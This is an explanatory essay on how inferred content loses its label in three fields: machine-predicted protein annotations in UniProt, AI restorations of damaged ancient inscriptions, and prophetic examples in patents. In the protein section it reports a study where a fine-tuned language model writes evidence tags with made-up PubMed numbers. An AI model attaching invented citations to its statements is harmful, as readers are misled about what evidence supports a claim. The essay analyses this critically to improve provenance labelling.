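Until 2022, UniProt listed more than 50 million proteins as "Uncharacterized protein", a name that was accurate but didn't describe their function. Google Research then developed ProtNLM, a language model that takes an amino acid sequence and writes a protein name in English. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* announced that the model had added over 40 million annotations. By 2024, according to Bateman and colleagues, it had named more than 28 million proteins in the then-current release.

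UniProt records the source of each statement in an entry. The source may be a paper, a rule or the algorithm that generated the statement, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*. For a name predicted by ProtNLM, the source is the algorithm, and the entry doesn't show how confident the model was. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with the Google researcher Andreea Gane, directs users to two notebooks. One runs a version of the model and displays its score and its ten best predictions. The other searches for the predicted words in the protein's own entry and in those of related proteins.

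A biologist who looks up a protein can therefore see that a model named it, but has to run code to find out the model's confidence. Many people will read only the name. They could tell from "Uncharacterized protein" that nobody knew the function, but a specific name gives them no such warning unless they also check its source.

Gane says the model is hard to test because a protein can have several correct names, and when biologists know little about a protein, even a human expert may be unable to tell whether the prediction is accurate or amounts to a discovery. Developers can measure accuracy on proteins that already have good names, but the model's task is to name the others. UniProt also planned to use ProtNLM to predict functions and enzyme numbers. In a presentation, Wu, a member of the UniProt consortium, listed a strategy for gathering evidence on those predictions as work in progress.

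### 453 predictions for *E. coli*

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is among the best-studied organisms, yet biologists don't know the precise function of about a quarter of its proteins. DeepECTransformer, a machine-learning system, predicted EC numbers for more than 450 of these proteins, and its developers confirmed three of the predictions in laboratory tests. EC numbers classify enzymes by the reactions they speed up. Each number has four parts, from the general type of reaction to details such as the exact molecule the enzyme acts on.

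De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked 453 of the predictions one by one against databases and published papers:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but not new | 136 | 30.0% |
| Correct but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6.0% |
| Correct, from papers that UniProt had not captured | 3 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9.3% |
| Repetition of an EC number given to many proteins | 126 | 27.8% |
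| Wrong paralog | 42 | 9.3% |
| Wrong in another way | 77 | 17.0% |

Of the 136 predictions in the top row, 121 matched an EC number that was in UniProt by August 2024, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version used for training. As with some of the Erdős answers, a match may be recalled from the training data, so "retrieved" is the safest label for most of these predictions.

Excluding the 163 predictions that repeated UniProt or were vaguer than it leaves 290. Of these, three were correct, 42 were undecidable, and 245 conflicted with the evidence. The overall rate of correct answers, 36.6%, is therefore a poor guide to how well the system predicts functions that UniProt doesn't already list.

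The repetitions arise because the system assigns common EC numbers to unrelated proteins. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the system finds nothing it can use in a sequence, it predicts labels that were common in its training data.

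Paralogs are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. The copies often remain similar while their functions diverge, so a program that relies on similarity may assign one copy's function to the other. The system predicted that the protein YeiI processes pseudouridine, a building block of RNA. *E. coli* has a related enzyme, PsuK, that does this. Mutants without PsuK can't live on pseudouridine, but they could if YeiI had the same function.

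Human curators avoid many such errors by asking whether a prediction makes sense for the organism. The system labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. It also predicted that EutK, part of the shell around a compartment in the cell, modifies RNA. Another protein is known to make that modification, and a mutant without that protein lacks the modification.

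### A true measurement of the wrong thing

One of the three predictions that the developers confirmed in the laboratory was that a protein called YciO does the same job as its relative TsaC, which carries out the first step in a chemical change to certain RNA molecules. YciO produced the expected substance in a test tube. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues nevertheless classify the prediction as wrong, because TsaC works about 20,000 times faster under similar conditions and experiments show that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job in living cells.

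The test supports the claim that YciO *can* carry out the reaction, but not that this is its function in the cell. YciO may have kept a trace of an ancestral ability. A code such as IDA doesn't capture this distinction by itself. Li's rule of adding a "paired non-claim" would help, since a curator could state alongside the test-tube result that it does not establish YciO's role in the cell.

The other two laboratory confirmations were more convincing. The prediction for YgfF was correct, though an existing classification of its protein family already suggested the same function. The prediction for YjdM remains uncertain because the neighbouring genes in most other bacteria suggest a different role.

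The re-examination covers one system and one bacterium, and later experiments could confirm some of the rejected predictions. When DeepECTransformer was right, a few amino acids, often at known working parts of the enzyme, strongly influenced the prediction, but no part of the sequence stood out when it was wrong. If this pattern holds for other proteins, developers could attach a warning to predictions where no part stands out.

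### How one error becomes many

Most annotations in UniProt come from similarity to another protein, whose own annotation may have come from a third. Suppose that a laboratory has established the function of protein A. Software copies it to B because B resembles A, then from B to C, and so on up to F. If each of the five transfers is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is:

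```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77
```

Almost a quarter of the annotations at the end of such chains would be wrong, even though each step looked reliable. This estimate ignores the small chance that a second error restores the right answer. Every annotation in the chain would have the same code, IEA, which doesn't show how many transfers came before.

If the software had instead copied the function directly from A to each of the five, with a 95% chance of being right each time, the fifth copy would be as reliable as the first. The phylogenetic annotations in the Gene Ontology use this approach as far as possible, and curators can trace each one to the experiments behind it.

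Real errors are also less evenly spread than in the example. Once a function is assigned to the wrong paralog, software may copy it to that paralog's relatives in thousands of species. According to de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, annotation pipelines that ignore differences between paralogs have mislabelled up to 80% of the members of some protein families, and the problem has grown over time.

Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, tracked individual sentences through old releases of UniProtKB. In May 2012 the unreviewed section contained about 26.7 million sentences of commentary, of which only about 8,000 were distinct. They found 8,355 sentences that curators had removed from the entry where they first appeared but that remained in other entries.

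According to one such sentence, a protein "may have an essential function in lipopolysaccharides biosynthesis", the making of molecules found in a bacterium's outer membrane. Curators removed the sentence from the original entry and added a caution about the earlier belief, but a copy remained in a second entry for three more years.

Bell and colleagues examined 122 of the surviving sentences. They judged 36 erroneous, 14 possibly erroneous and 28 accurate. Another 29 were merely inconsistent, for example because someone had corrected the grammar in only one place. The remaining 15 appeared in too many entries to analyse. These judgements were partly subjective, and the researchers had to infer the copying from identical wording. The figures are also old, but there is still good reason to record sources, because a curator who finds an error needs to know where the copies are.

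Some text in the reviewed section also comes from the unreviewed one. Bell and colleagues found 8,649 sentences that first appeared in unreviewed entries, which get weaker checks, and later appeared in reviewed ones. Curators had presumably approved them by then.

A trained model's predictions are harder to trace to their sources. When software copies a function from one protein to another, the database can record the first protein as the source. ProtNLM learned from names in both the reviewed and unreviewed sections, so its output may depend on millions of entries, including earlier automatic predictions. If curators correct one of those entries, nobody can list the names that depended on it.

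### Evidence tags that a model made up

UniProt's own tags come from the people and programs that produce the annotations. A language model can write a tag as ordinary text, without any of the evidence the tag refers to. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko, September 2026) contains an example.

Researchers further trained a small general-purpose language model on almost 73,000 reviewed UniProt entries. The model received only a protein's amino acid sequence and had to write the organism's name and a description of the protein's function. The descriptions in its training data ended with evidence tags, so it learned to write evidence tags too. They then tested the model on 1,444 proteins held back from training.

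| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model's descriptions with an evidence tag | 87.0% |
| Curators' descriptions with an evidence tag | 88.2% |
| Model's descriptions that cite at least one PubMed number | 31.3% |
| Of those, share with at least one number absent from the real entry | 96.9% |
| Of those, share with any number in common with the real entry | 3.5% |

The model had learned almost exactly how often curators add a tag, but its PubMed numbers were nearly always different from theirs. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko explain that this was bound to happen because a PubMed number is an arbitrary integer unrelated to a protein's sequence, so the model could not have worked it out from the input. The tags are therefore fabricated, even the few whose numbers match the real entry.

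The fabrication is largely separate from errors in the biology. Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 10 with the tags removed, giving 12.7% of them full marks and 42.6% zero. Of the descriptions with full marks that cited papers, 80% cited at least one that was not in the real entry. A reader could therefore find false evidence attached to a true statement about a protein, or an equally convincing tag on a false one.

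Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko consider a made-up citation easy to detect, since a program can look up the number in PubMed. This may be optimistic, because PubMed assigns numbers more or less in order, so an invented one may well belong to a real paper on another subject. A person or program still has to check that the paper is about this protein and supports the statement. They also propose removing the tags from the training data and having a separate search step attach references to papers it has actually found, which is a sounder approach.

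### What newer general-purpose models can do

That experiment used a small model. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, November 2026) tested much larger models that were not specially trained for the task: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. The prompts contained only sequences and questions, and the models had no search tools.

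In part of the study, Mungall and Joachimiak took 20 active kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and changed one amino acid that the reaction normally depends on. All three models classified every original kinase as active and all of these mutants as inactive. A program that only recognised the kinase family would have classified the mutants as active too.

To test whether the models were reacting to any change, the researchers also made 58 control alterations to amino acids with no known function. Both Claude models called all 58 resulting proteins active. When the alteration was at a catalytic site, Fable called 3 of 58 proteins active and Opus called 8. The test shows that the models respond to the right positions, but it cannot show that every answer was correct because nobody measured the mutants in a laboratory.

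| Task | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with at least one domain family named correctly | 39 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| Scrambled sequences wrongly given a domain | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Function named correctly, proteins with no close match among earlier known structures | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

A domain is a section of a protein that folds and often works as a unit. The low scores for function come from a small sample, which two copies of a Claude model graded. Even so, the scores suggest that recognising parts of a protein is easier than saying what the whole protein does.

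The models' predictions also differed from UniProt's annotation of an enzyme called YrfG. UniProt places a key amino acid at position 9, based on similarity to other proteins, while all three models placed it at position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak compared YrfG with seven relatives whose key position has experimental support, and in all seven, that position corresponded to 16 in YrfG. Predicted structures also supported position 16. UniProt's annotation is probably an error of the kind that spreads through copying, though nobody has yet tested the position by experiment.

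A model's agreement with UniProt can be less impressive than its disagreement. The researchers gave the models 20 proteins that UniProt names as inactive kinases, and the models called 18 or 19 inactive. In nearly all of those answers, the models also gave a protein name that included "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so they had probably memorized the entry. Published experiments had found kinase activity in at least two of the 20, so the models may have repeated UniProt's mistake.

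None of these answers came with a source, and the models were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Mungall and Joachimiak recommend having the models propose annotations and other tools check them. Until it is checked, an answer such as "position 16" is a hypothesis. The comparison with the seven relatives makes it a well-supported inference, and an evidence code should refer to that comparison.

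### What a code leaves out

The Gene Ontology Consortium describes an evidence code as showing how an annotation is supported. This is closer to what a code can do than EMBL-EBI's description of a curator-assigned code as giving "an assessment of the strength of the evidence". A curator relying only on the test-tube result for YciO could have assigned IDA, an experimental code, and the annotation would still have been misleading. An electronic annotation copied from a well-studied gene to its only counterpart in a closely related species may be much more reliable.

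Users could judge reliability better if they had a measured error rate for each method. Mitchener and colleagues published such rates for three types of statement in Kosmos's reports. The error rate would fit well in the method reference on each electronic annotation. It would also help to show how many times an annotation has been transferred since the last experiment.

Ignoring evidence codes is sometimes the practical choice. Researchers who study a little-known species often borrow annotations from a better-known relative, and *How far can you borrow?* notes that the software for this usually copies all of them, including electronic annotations. When the study restricted borrowing to experimental annotations, only 30 of its 111 reference species had enough of them. Even for those 30, the similarity between the borrowed annotations and the experimental findings fell from 0.68 to 0.42,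 because so few annotations were left to borrow.

They did use the codes to judge how well borrowing works, by comparing the results only with experimental annotations. Many electronic annotations come from the same kind of borrowing, so including them would have meant checking predictions against other predictions.

Other researchers merge codes that the scheme keeps separate. *Expansion of the functional genomics GRACE library*, a study of the yeast *Candida albicans*, sorted genes by how much is known about them. Its "experimentally characterized" group included genes coded TAS (an author's statement) or IC (a curator's inference). An experiment may well underlie such a statement, but the code doesn't guarantee one.

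*ScGOclust* describes a tool for comparing cell types between distant species that makes fuller use of the scheme. Its standard setting leaves out electronic annotations. A stricter setting also removes most computational and phylogenetic annotations, author statements without a traceable source, and annotations based on changes in a gene's activity. It excludes this last group, even though its code belongs to the experimental family, because a gene may become more active during a process without taking part in it.

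## Missing text supplied in damaged inscriptions

A Gene Ontology evidence code covers a whole statement about a gene, but editors of ancient inscriptions label their inferences letter by letter, because a stone can break in the middle of a word. Epigraphers, the scholars who study inscriptions, infer the lost letters from the space available and from similar wording in other texts. Since 2019, AI models have also proposed restorations. The missing piece of stone is usually lost for good, so nobody can check most of these restorations individually.

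### Brackets and underdots

Editors use a set of marks called the Leiden Conventions, which date from the early 1930s and have nothing to do with the Leiden Declaration on mathematics. An altar of 211 CE from Mainz in Germany has the words *Tutelae loci pro salute*, "to the guardian of this place, for the health". The altar is intact, but suppose that a piece had broken off and that the first letter of *salute* was barely legible. An editor could then print:

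```
Tutelae [loci pro] ṣalute
```

*Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) explains that square brackets enclose a proposed restoration of lost text and that a dot marks a partly legible letter. Unmarked letters outside the brackets are clear on the stone. An editor who could count the lost letters but not restore them would print `Tutelae [-------] ṣalute`, with one hyphen for each lost letter.

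The brackets separate what an editor saw from what an editor inferred, but they don't show how good the inference was. Careful editors deal with this partly by leaving some gaps unfilled. In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) counted the gaps in 1,184 medieval legal documents from Bologna. Editors had supplied text for about half of them, mostly where the gap was short or the wording followed a formula. For another 43% they only estimated the length, and for the rest they gave neither text nor length.

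### Ithaca's ranked restorations

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a Google DeepMind model that restores Greek inscriptions. The researchers trained it on 78,608 inscriptions by hiding stretches of text and having it predict the hidden characters. For a real gap, Ithaca calculates the probability of each letter at each missing position, searches for the most probable combinations and returns the top 20 in order.

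Ithaca ranked *symmachia* (alliance) first for a six-letter gap in an Athenian decree, followed by *ekklesia* (assembly) and *proxenia* (a treaty between a state and a foreigner). In Greek, all three words have eight letters and the same last two, so an editor has to choose among them on grounds other than length or ending.

To measure accuracy, the researchers hid between one and ten characters of surviving text. They also gave some of these gaps to two graduate students with seven years of training, who could search Ithaca's training texts for parallels. The students averaged 50 restorations in two hours. The character error rate in the table is the number of single-letter corrections needed to fix an answer, divided by the length of the gap.

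| Who restored the text | First answer correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Students with Ithaca's top 20 | 71.7% | 18.3% |

Assael and colleagues don't present this as a contest between people and machines, because two students can't represent all historians and Ithaca can't use the historical context. The last row is the most informative. Ithaca's list included the right answer 78.3% of the time across the full test set, so the students seem to have been good at recognising correct restorations they would not have thought of themselves.

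### Aeneas and 23 historians

Aeneas, a later model from the same laboratory, covers Latin. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it was trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions, lists the closest parallels to a text and can restore a gap of unknown length. Its top 20 suggestions included the right text for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters, or 58% when the length was unknown.

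Twenty-three people, from master's students to professors, tested Aeneas on 60 inscriptions under time pressure. They worked first without its help, then with either its parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. ZME Science's *Google’s DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* reports that their character error rate fell from 39% to 21% with the predictions, lower than Aeneas's own rate. Because the unaided attempt came first, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the inscriptions a second time.

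Accuracy differs between kinds of words, which the average doesn't show. Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, gave Aeneas about two thirds of a complete inscription from Germany. He told The Debrief (*Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*) that it filled in common words correctly but was "not even close" on names and numbers. Names and numbers are often what a historian most wants from an inscription.

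In one of DeepMind's own demonstrations, the team deleted *loci pro* from the text of the Mainz altar, and Aeneas proposed five restorations. *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a critic's blog post, points out that the first choice left out *loci* and only the second was right. The third had *Aug*, for the goddess Tutela Augusta. The team described all five as accurate in context and language, which may be fair, but four of them were not on the stone. If the altar had been broken there, nobody could have told from the Latin alone that the top choice was wrong.

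### What newer models add

Two models from 2026 have outperformed Ithaca and Aeneas. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) tested their model on 3,000 gaps made by hiding text in Ithaca's test set, with 300 gaps of each length from one to ten characters. The model's top prediction was correct 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for the Greek version of Aeneas.

Apollo Restore, which also handles papyri, can work without knowing the length of a gap. McGovern and colleagues tested it on gaps of up to 20 characters and gave every length equal weight. On inscriptions, its first choice was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Ithaca's. The inscriptions came from outside the collection that Ithaca learned from, which may also have lowered the scores. Still, a single accuracy figure means little unless readers know how long the gaps were.

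McGovern and colleagues also looked at real gaps, where the only comparison is an editor's restoration. They took cases in which the model and the editor disagreed and showed experts both versions without saying which was which. The experts could judge only which version was more plausible. For inscriptions, they preferred the editor's version in 56.3% of judgements and the model's in 19.8%, and rated the two equal in 16.8%.

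The paper reports that Apollo Restore was at least as good as human editors in 77% of cases. This figure applies to everyday papyri such as receipts and letters, and it includes the 63% of gaps where the model gave the same text as the editor. Matching an editor is weaker support than correctly restoring known characters that were hidden from the model, because the editor may also be wrong.

### Restorations that lose their brackets

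Historians call the mistake of treating a restoration as if it were on the stone "history from square brackets". AI training can repeat this mistake on a large scale. Assael and colleagues kept editors' restorations in Ithaca's training data so that the model had more text to learn from. McGovern and colleagues likewise filled in existing restorations before hiding new stretches of text. The models therefore learned from editors' conjectures as well as from carved letters.

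Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca offers suggestions, not certainties, and that the conjectures it learned from were plausible to experts. This is a reasonable defence of using Ithaca as a source of ideas, but not of using it to confirm an old restoration, which may have been in its training data. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland make this objection, and have released ten versions of their model for inscriptions and papyri, each trained with a different tenth of the documents left out. An editor can choose a version that wasn't trained on the text in question, although it may have been trained on a commentary that discusses the text.

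### A mark for machine restorations

McGovern and colleagues want generated restorations labelled "machine-proposed". In *AI for the ancient world*, a classicist's assessment of Aeneas, Evans (2025) considers a restoration by Aeneas equivalent to a speculative one by a human authority, and just as able to mislead unwary readers. This is a reason to think that ordinary brackets might be enough.

Both positions make sense because brackets and labels of origin serve different purposes. Square brackets mark letters missing from the stone, whether a machine or a professor proposed them. A label of origin shows which of the two it was, and this matters because readers can ask a professor for reasons but can't assume there is any argument behind a model's fluent Greek. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that such text can enter the scholarly record and acquire "unearned authority" as people cite it.

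A sensible rule would label a restoration according to whether an editor has reviewed it. If an editor has examined a model's proposal and argues for it, the editor is responsible for the restoration and can credit the model in a note. If no editor has done so, the proposal needs its own visible mark, much as electronic annotations have their own code in the Gene Ontology. The note should name the model and version, list the main rival restorations, and record whether the model had already seen an edition of the text. The mark should also be machine-readable, so that developers can keep one model's guesses out of the next model's training data.

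### Evidence or only a hypothesis?

Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, ask what kind of thing a generated reconstruction is. Their examples are pots rather than inscriptions. IberianVoxel, a real system, reconstructs broken Iberian pottery as 3D models. AlphaPot is an imaginary successor, trained on a huge number of scans, that does very well on pots whose original shape is known. Someone then gives it a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found.

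If AlphaPot's reconstruction is a hypothesis, archaeologists need evidence for it before they rely on it, but if it is evidence, they can already use it to support further claims, such as that two communities traded with each other. Khosrowi and Finn see the difference as one of context, in that a mere hypothesis has no support yet, while evidence has enough to support something else. They compare the reconstruction to an intact, similar pot from the same layer of soil and to an expert's judgement, both familiar kinds of evidence.

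Philosophers have had a similar argument about computer simulations. A climate model calculates what follows from the equations and measurements scientists put into it. Sceptics conclude that its results are predictions, because a person who could do all the reasoning unaided would learn nothing from them. Wendy Parker (2022) takes the middle position that a simulation result can be "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. It can give new knowledge to people who have no access to that other evidence, or who don't understand how it bears on the claim.

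Khosrowi and Finn argue that the output of a well-tested system like AlphaPot is at least higher-order evidence, and may be more:

1. Scientists build a simulation from equations they already know, but nobody has equations for the shapes of Iberian pots. AlphaPot has to find the regularities in the scans itself.
2. On one view, a pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. AlphaPot would then only bring out what the scans already contained.
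3. On another view, a pattern comes into existence when someone, or some system, works out a way to represent the objects. AlphaPot would then have added something.
4. If so, its output could be "synthetic evidence", new even to experts who have the same scans but can't make the same inference.

They offer this last step as a sketch, and leave open what historians should do with such evidence.

Parker's category fits Aeneas well. The blog's author found 2,976 uses of *salute* in a database of Latin inscriptions, and *pro* comes before it in 2,920 of them, or 98%. When Aeneas restores *pro*, the restoration is a sign that this evidence exists, and the list of parallels Aeneas provides helps a historian find some of it. A historian who has read the parallels should not count the restoration as further evidence.

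Synthetic evidence is harder to accept here. Suppose the Mainz altar had broken and a historian was counting dedications to the guardians of places. A model would restore *loci* because other stones have it, so adding the altar to the count would count the evidence from those stones twice. The restoration may be evidence of what this altar said, but it can't be an independent example of the pattern that produced it. This holds on either view of what patterns are.

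### When the original is lost for good

If a model relies on patterns that no expert can see, the main reason to believe a restoration is the model's accuracy in tests where known letters were hidden. An accuracy of 74.5% would justify roughly that much confidence in the model's first choice, provided that the real gap resembles the test gaps.

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland caution that artificial gaps differ from real damage, so a model's accuracy in filling them may not carry over to damaged inscriptions. Test gaps fall inside text that has survived, while a broken edge removes the context on one side. People also defaced some inscriptions on purpose, and the words they chose to remove are not a random sample. The researchers add that their model always gives an answer and that they have not measured how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so an editor can't tell which restorations to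 trust.

Restorations can occasionally be partly checked. The editors of a papyrus from Herculaneum, carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE, were unsure of a passage about human nature. Apollo Restore's top-ranked restoration from the printed text was "we are by nature diverse". When McGovern and colleagues changed one nearby letter, following an alternative in the editors' notes, the top-ranked restoration became "to do as is in our nature". They think images of the papyrus support the second version. The reliability of a restoration therefore depends on whether the surrounding letters have been read correctly.

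*Predicting the Past* (2026), which deals with gaps in the historical record more generally, recommends that historians state what they think filled a gap, so that later discoveries can test their judgement. Editors could do the same by recording each machine restoration with its date, so that it can be checked if a missing fragment is found. For most stones no fragment will be found, and the label should then give the method's accuracy on similar gaps and state that nobody has confirmed this restoration.

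### Inferred letters and invented ones

A restoration is inferred when someone can point to the premises, such as traces of ink, the size of the gap or a set of parallels, and explain why they support this text over the alternatives. Even a name can be inferred in this way. An Egyptian tax receipt of 65 CE is missing its issuer's name, but a man called Germanos signed it. Apollo Restore ranked Germanos first for the gap, and experts can justify that restoration from the signature. Three of the four experts who worked on the receipt without the model missed the name.

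If nothing in the text or its parallels supports one name over dozens of others of the same length, a name supplied for the gap is an invention, however high the model ranks it. A single gap can contain both inferences and inventions. In the imagined break on the Mainz altar, *pro* is a strong inference and *loci* a weaker one, while the name of a particular official would be an invention. Any of these readings becomes a fabrication if someone copies it without the brackets, as though the letters were on the stone.

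## Patent examples that describe experiments never run

American patent lawyers use verb tense to show that nobody has carried out an experiment described in a patent. Most scientists who read patents probably don't know this convention.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing a description that would enable a skilled person in the field to make and use the invention. In chemistry and biology, the description often includes examples, such as a recipe for a compound or a test of a drug on rats. A working example reports work that somebody did. A prophetic example, also called a paper example, describes an experiment that nobody has performed and predicts its result, which does not count as fabrication.

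### The tense rule

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) accepts both kinds. Under the rule restated in the USPTO's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021), applicants may write prophetic examples in the present or future tense but not in the past. Here is a pair of sentences about an imaginary drug:

- Working example: "The mice received 5 mg of the compound daily, and after two weeks their tumours were 40% smaller."
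- Prophetic example: "The mice receive 5 mg of the compound daily, and after two weeks their tumours are 40% smaller."

An applicant who knowingly writes that an experiment "was conducted" when it wasn't commits fraud. The USPTO cites a case in which an inventor wrote his examples entirely in the past tense and later admitted he had never done the experiments. The office recommends a heading or a word such as "predicted" as a "best practice", but doesn't require either. An applicant also doesn't have to guarantee that a prophetic example, one describing an experiment that hasn't been run, works.

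In *Prophetic Patents* (2019), the law professor Janet Freilich quotes a patent on Botox as a painkiller that contains both real and hypothetical examples. The past-tense example describes injections given to rats. The present-tense example describes an invented 46-year-old woman with an arthritic shoulder who gets an injection and feels much better within a week. In another patent, a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer takes a plant extract for three years and his tumour shrinks, although real experiments have found the extract to be extremely toxic.

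The USPTO once tried a stricter rule. In 1980 a federal court in Delaware complained that the office was letting applicants mislead it and the public. In January 1981 the office told applicants to identify any tests that were only simulated or predicted, and barred them from giving results for those tests. Nine months later it withdrew most of this, saying the wording "went further than was intended", but kept the rule about tense.

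### Counting them by their verbs

Freilich used the tense rule to find out how common prophetic examples are. She collected more than 2.2 million American patents and applications in chemistry and biology, going back to 1976 for patents and 2001 for applications. A program split each examples section into individual examples and sorted them by tense.

| | Granted patents | Applications |
|---|---|---|
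| Documents collected | 1,160,471 | 1,054,087 |
| Documents with a separate examples section | 559,406 | 463,743 |
| Share of all examples that are prophetic | 17% | 16% |
| Of documents with examples, share with both kinds | 24% | 38% |
| Of documents with examples, share with only prophetic ones | 6% | 3% |

A patent agent checked 100 of the examples by hand and found that the program had missed six prophetic examples and wrongly counted three working ones as prophetic, so 17% is probably a little low. Neither the program nor the agent could tell whether an experiment had taken place, because both had only the text. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, print a present-tense recipe that ends with 1.8 g of a substance melting at 183–184 °C, and say only that the tense suggests nobody had made it. But it would be odd to predict a melting point that precisely, so the chemist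 may well have measured it and the drafter used the wrong tense.

Few prophetic examples involve imaginary patients. Of 1,000 that Freilich sampled, 1.9% involved humans and 91.4% involved no people, animals or cells. She also found that 42% gave only a procedure with no result, 17% gave a general result, and 41% gave a detailed result, usually with numbers.

### Ninety-nine citations out of a hundred

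Freilich tested whether scientists recognise prophetic examples by drawing a random sample of 100 patents that contained no working examples and that scientific publications had cited. For each patent, she took the first citing document on Google Scholar that was not itself a patent and checked whether its wording made clear that the cited information was prophetic. In 99 cases it did not. One article, for example, stated that a reaction "has been carried out". The exception was an article on microneedles, which explained that the idea was proposed in the 1970s but not demonstrated until the 1990s. Its author was named as an inventor on 34 patents and applications.

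Freilich and Ouellette repeat this count in their article in *Science*, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

Freilich describes all 99 citations as incorrect, which goes further than her test supports. A chemist can cite a patent for an idea or a method without believing that any particular experiment took place. Another passage she quotes, for example, says only that known methods of making a group of chemicals "include several intermediates". The test shows that readers of the citing articles could hardly ever tell that the patents contained no real data, but not how many made-up results have entered the scientific literature or how many of those are wrong.

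Nobody has measured how accurate prophetic examples are, and Freilich's evidence is indirect. Owners are more likely to abandon patents with more of them, perhaps because the experiments later failed, though owners abandon patents for many other reasons. She also read the examination files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples. Examiners had rejected all of these applications at some point because they doubted that the invention would work or was adequately explained, yet none of the files discussed the experiments being hypothetical.

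### How the label gets lost

Suppose a chemist cites the prophetic sentence about the mice. Scientists usually describe earlier experiments in the past tense, so the chemist writes that the compound "reduced tumours by 40% in mice" and adds the patent number. The patent's drafter had labelled the invented result correctly, but the chemist's sentence reports an experiment that never happened, although neither meant to deceive anyone. If a third author then cites only the chemist's article for the figure, readers won't even see that it came from a patent.

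Restorations in inscriptions lose their brackets in much the same way, but tense is a weaker label than brackets. A reader who has never seen square brackets in a Latin text can still notice them and ask what they mean. A present-tense verb looks like ordinary English, and anyone who paraphrases the sentence is likely to change the tense.

Tense can't always show whether an experiment was run. When an example consists only of numbers, the USPTO assumes that they are real. Ouellette points out in a post on the blog Written Description that Chinese verbs don't change form with tense, so a translation may not preserve the distinction (*Freilich & Ouellette*, 2019). Readers in China and India have little reason to look for it anyway, because patent law there doesn't recognise prophetic examples (IPWatchdog, 2021). Databases lose the distinction too. By 2013 the European Bioinformatics Institute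 had used software to extract 15 million chemical structures from patents, and a structure has no tense to show whether the experiment was run.

Even Freilich and Ouellette omit a qualification when they cite a draft of Freilich's study, writing that almost a quarter of American patents in these fields have at least one prophetic example. In her published table, the 24% is a share only of patents with an examples section, and it doesn't count those whose examples are all prophetic. With those included, the share is 30% of patents with an examples section, or about 14% of all the patents she collected.

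### The case for allowing untested examples

The main argument for prophetic examples is that they let inventors disclose their ideas earlier. Writing a prediction is faster and cheaper than running an experiment, and a small company may need a patent before anyone will pay for the experiment. Prophetic examples also let an inventor cover variations that would be tedious to test one by one. The inventors of a non-toxic base for air fresheners supplied seven untested recipes, including one for "Sea Breeze", and got a patent that covered many scents.

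Drug companies have a stronger version of the argument, because human trials are slow and expensive. When Bone Care sought a patent on an osteoporosis treatment, it included results from early trials and a prophetic example in which 35 men and women take the drug or a placebo for twelve months. A court later held that the example adequately supported the patent. The company sold millions of doses of the drug.

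Freilich replies that these cases are a small part of the total. Small companies, universities and individuals account for only 13% of prophetic examples, and examples with human subjects are rarer still. Patents with more prophetic examples tend to make narrower claims, whereas the argument implies they should make broader ones. She accepts that the examples may not cause the narrower claims, since inventors may use more of them when an invention is weak.

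She also doubts that disclosing a guess early does much good. A broad idea can inspire other people even if it is wrong, but a made-up dose of 2.5 mg probably won't. This is a good argument against invented results, but it is less convincing against the 42% of examples that give only a procedure, because a procedure can show a skilled reader how the inventor would do the work.

### The case for a plainer label

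Ouellette thinks it is hard to decide when to grant a patent but easy to decide on labelling. Even if the law should protect untested inventions, patents can be clear about what nobody has tested. Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 people who draft patents in chemistry and biology to find out whether clearer labels would have any drawbacks for inventors. Some of the drafters never used prophetic examples, and others used them in more than half of their applications.

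Drafters agreed that an openly labelled prediction would make an equally strong patent. Several said one advantage of the present practice was that investors might not be able to tell predictions from results. Freilich and Ouellette don't think this advantage is worth preserving. They propose a heading such as "hypothetical experiment", or an opening phrase such as "it is expected that". Freilich would also require applicants to use the future tense and to explain why they expect the prediction to hold.

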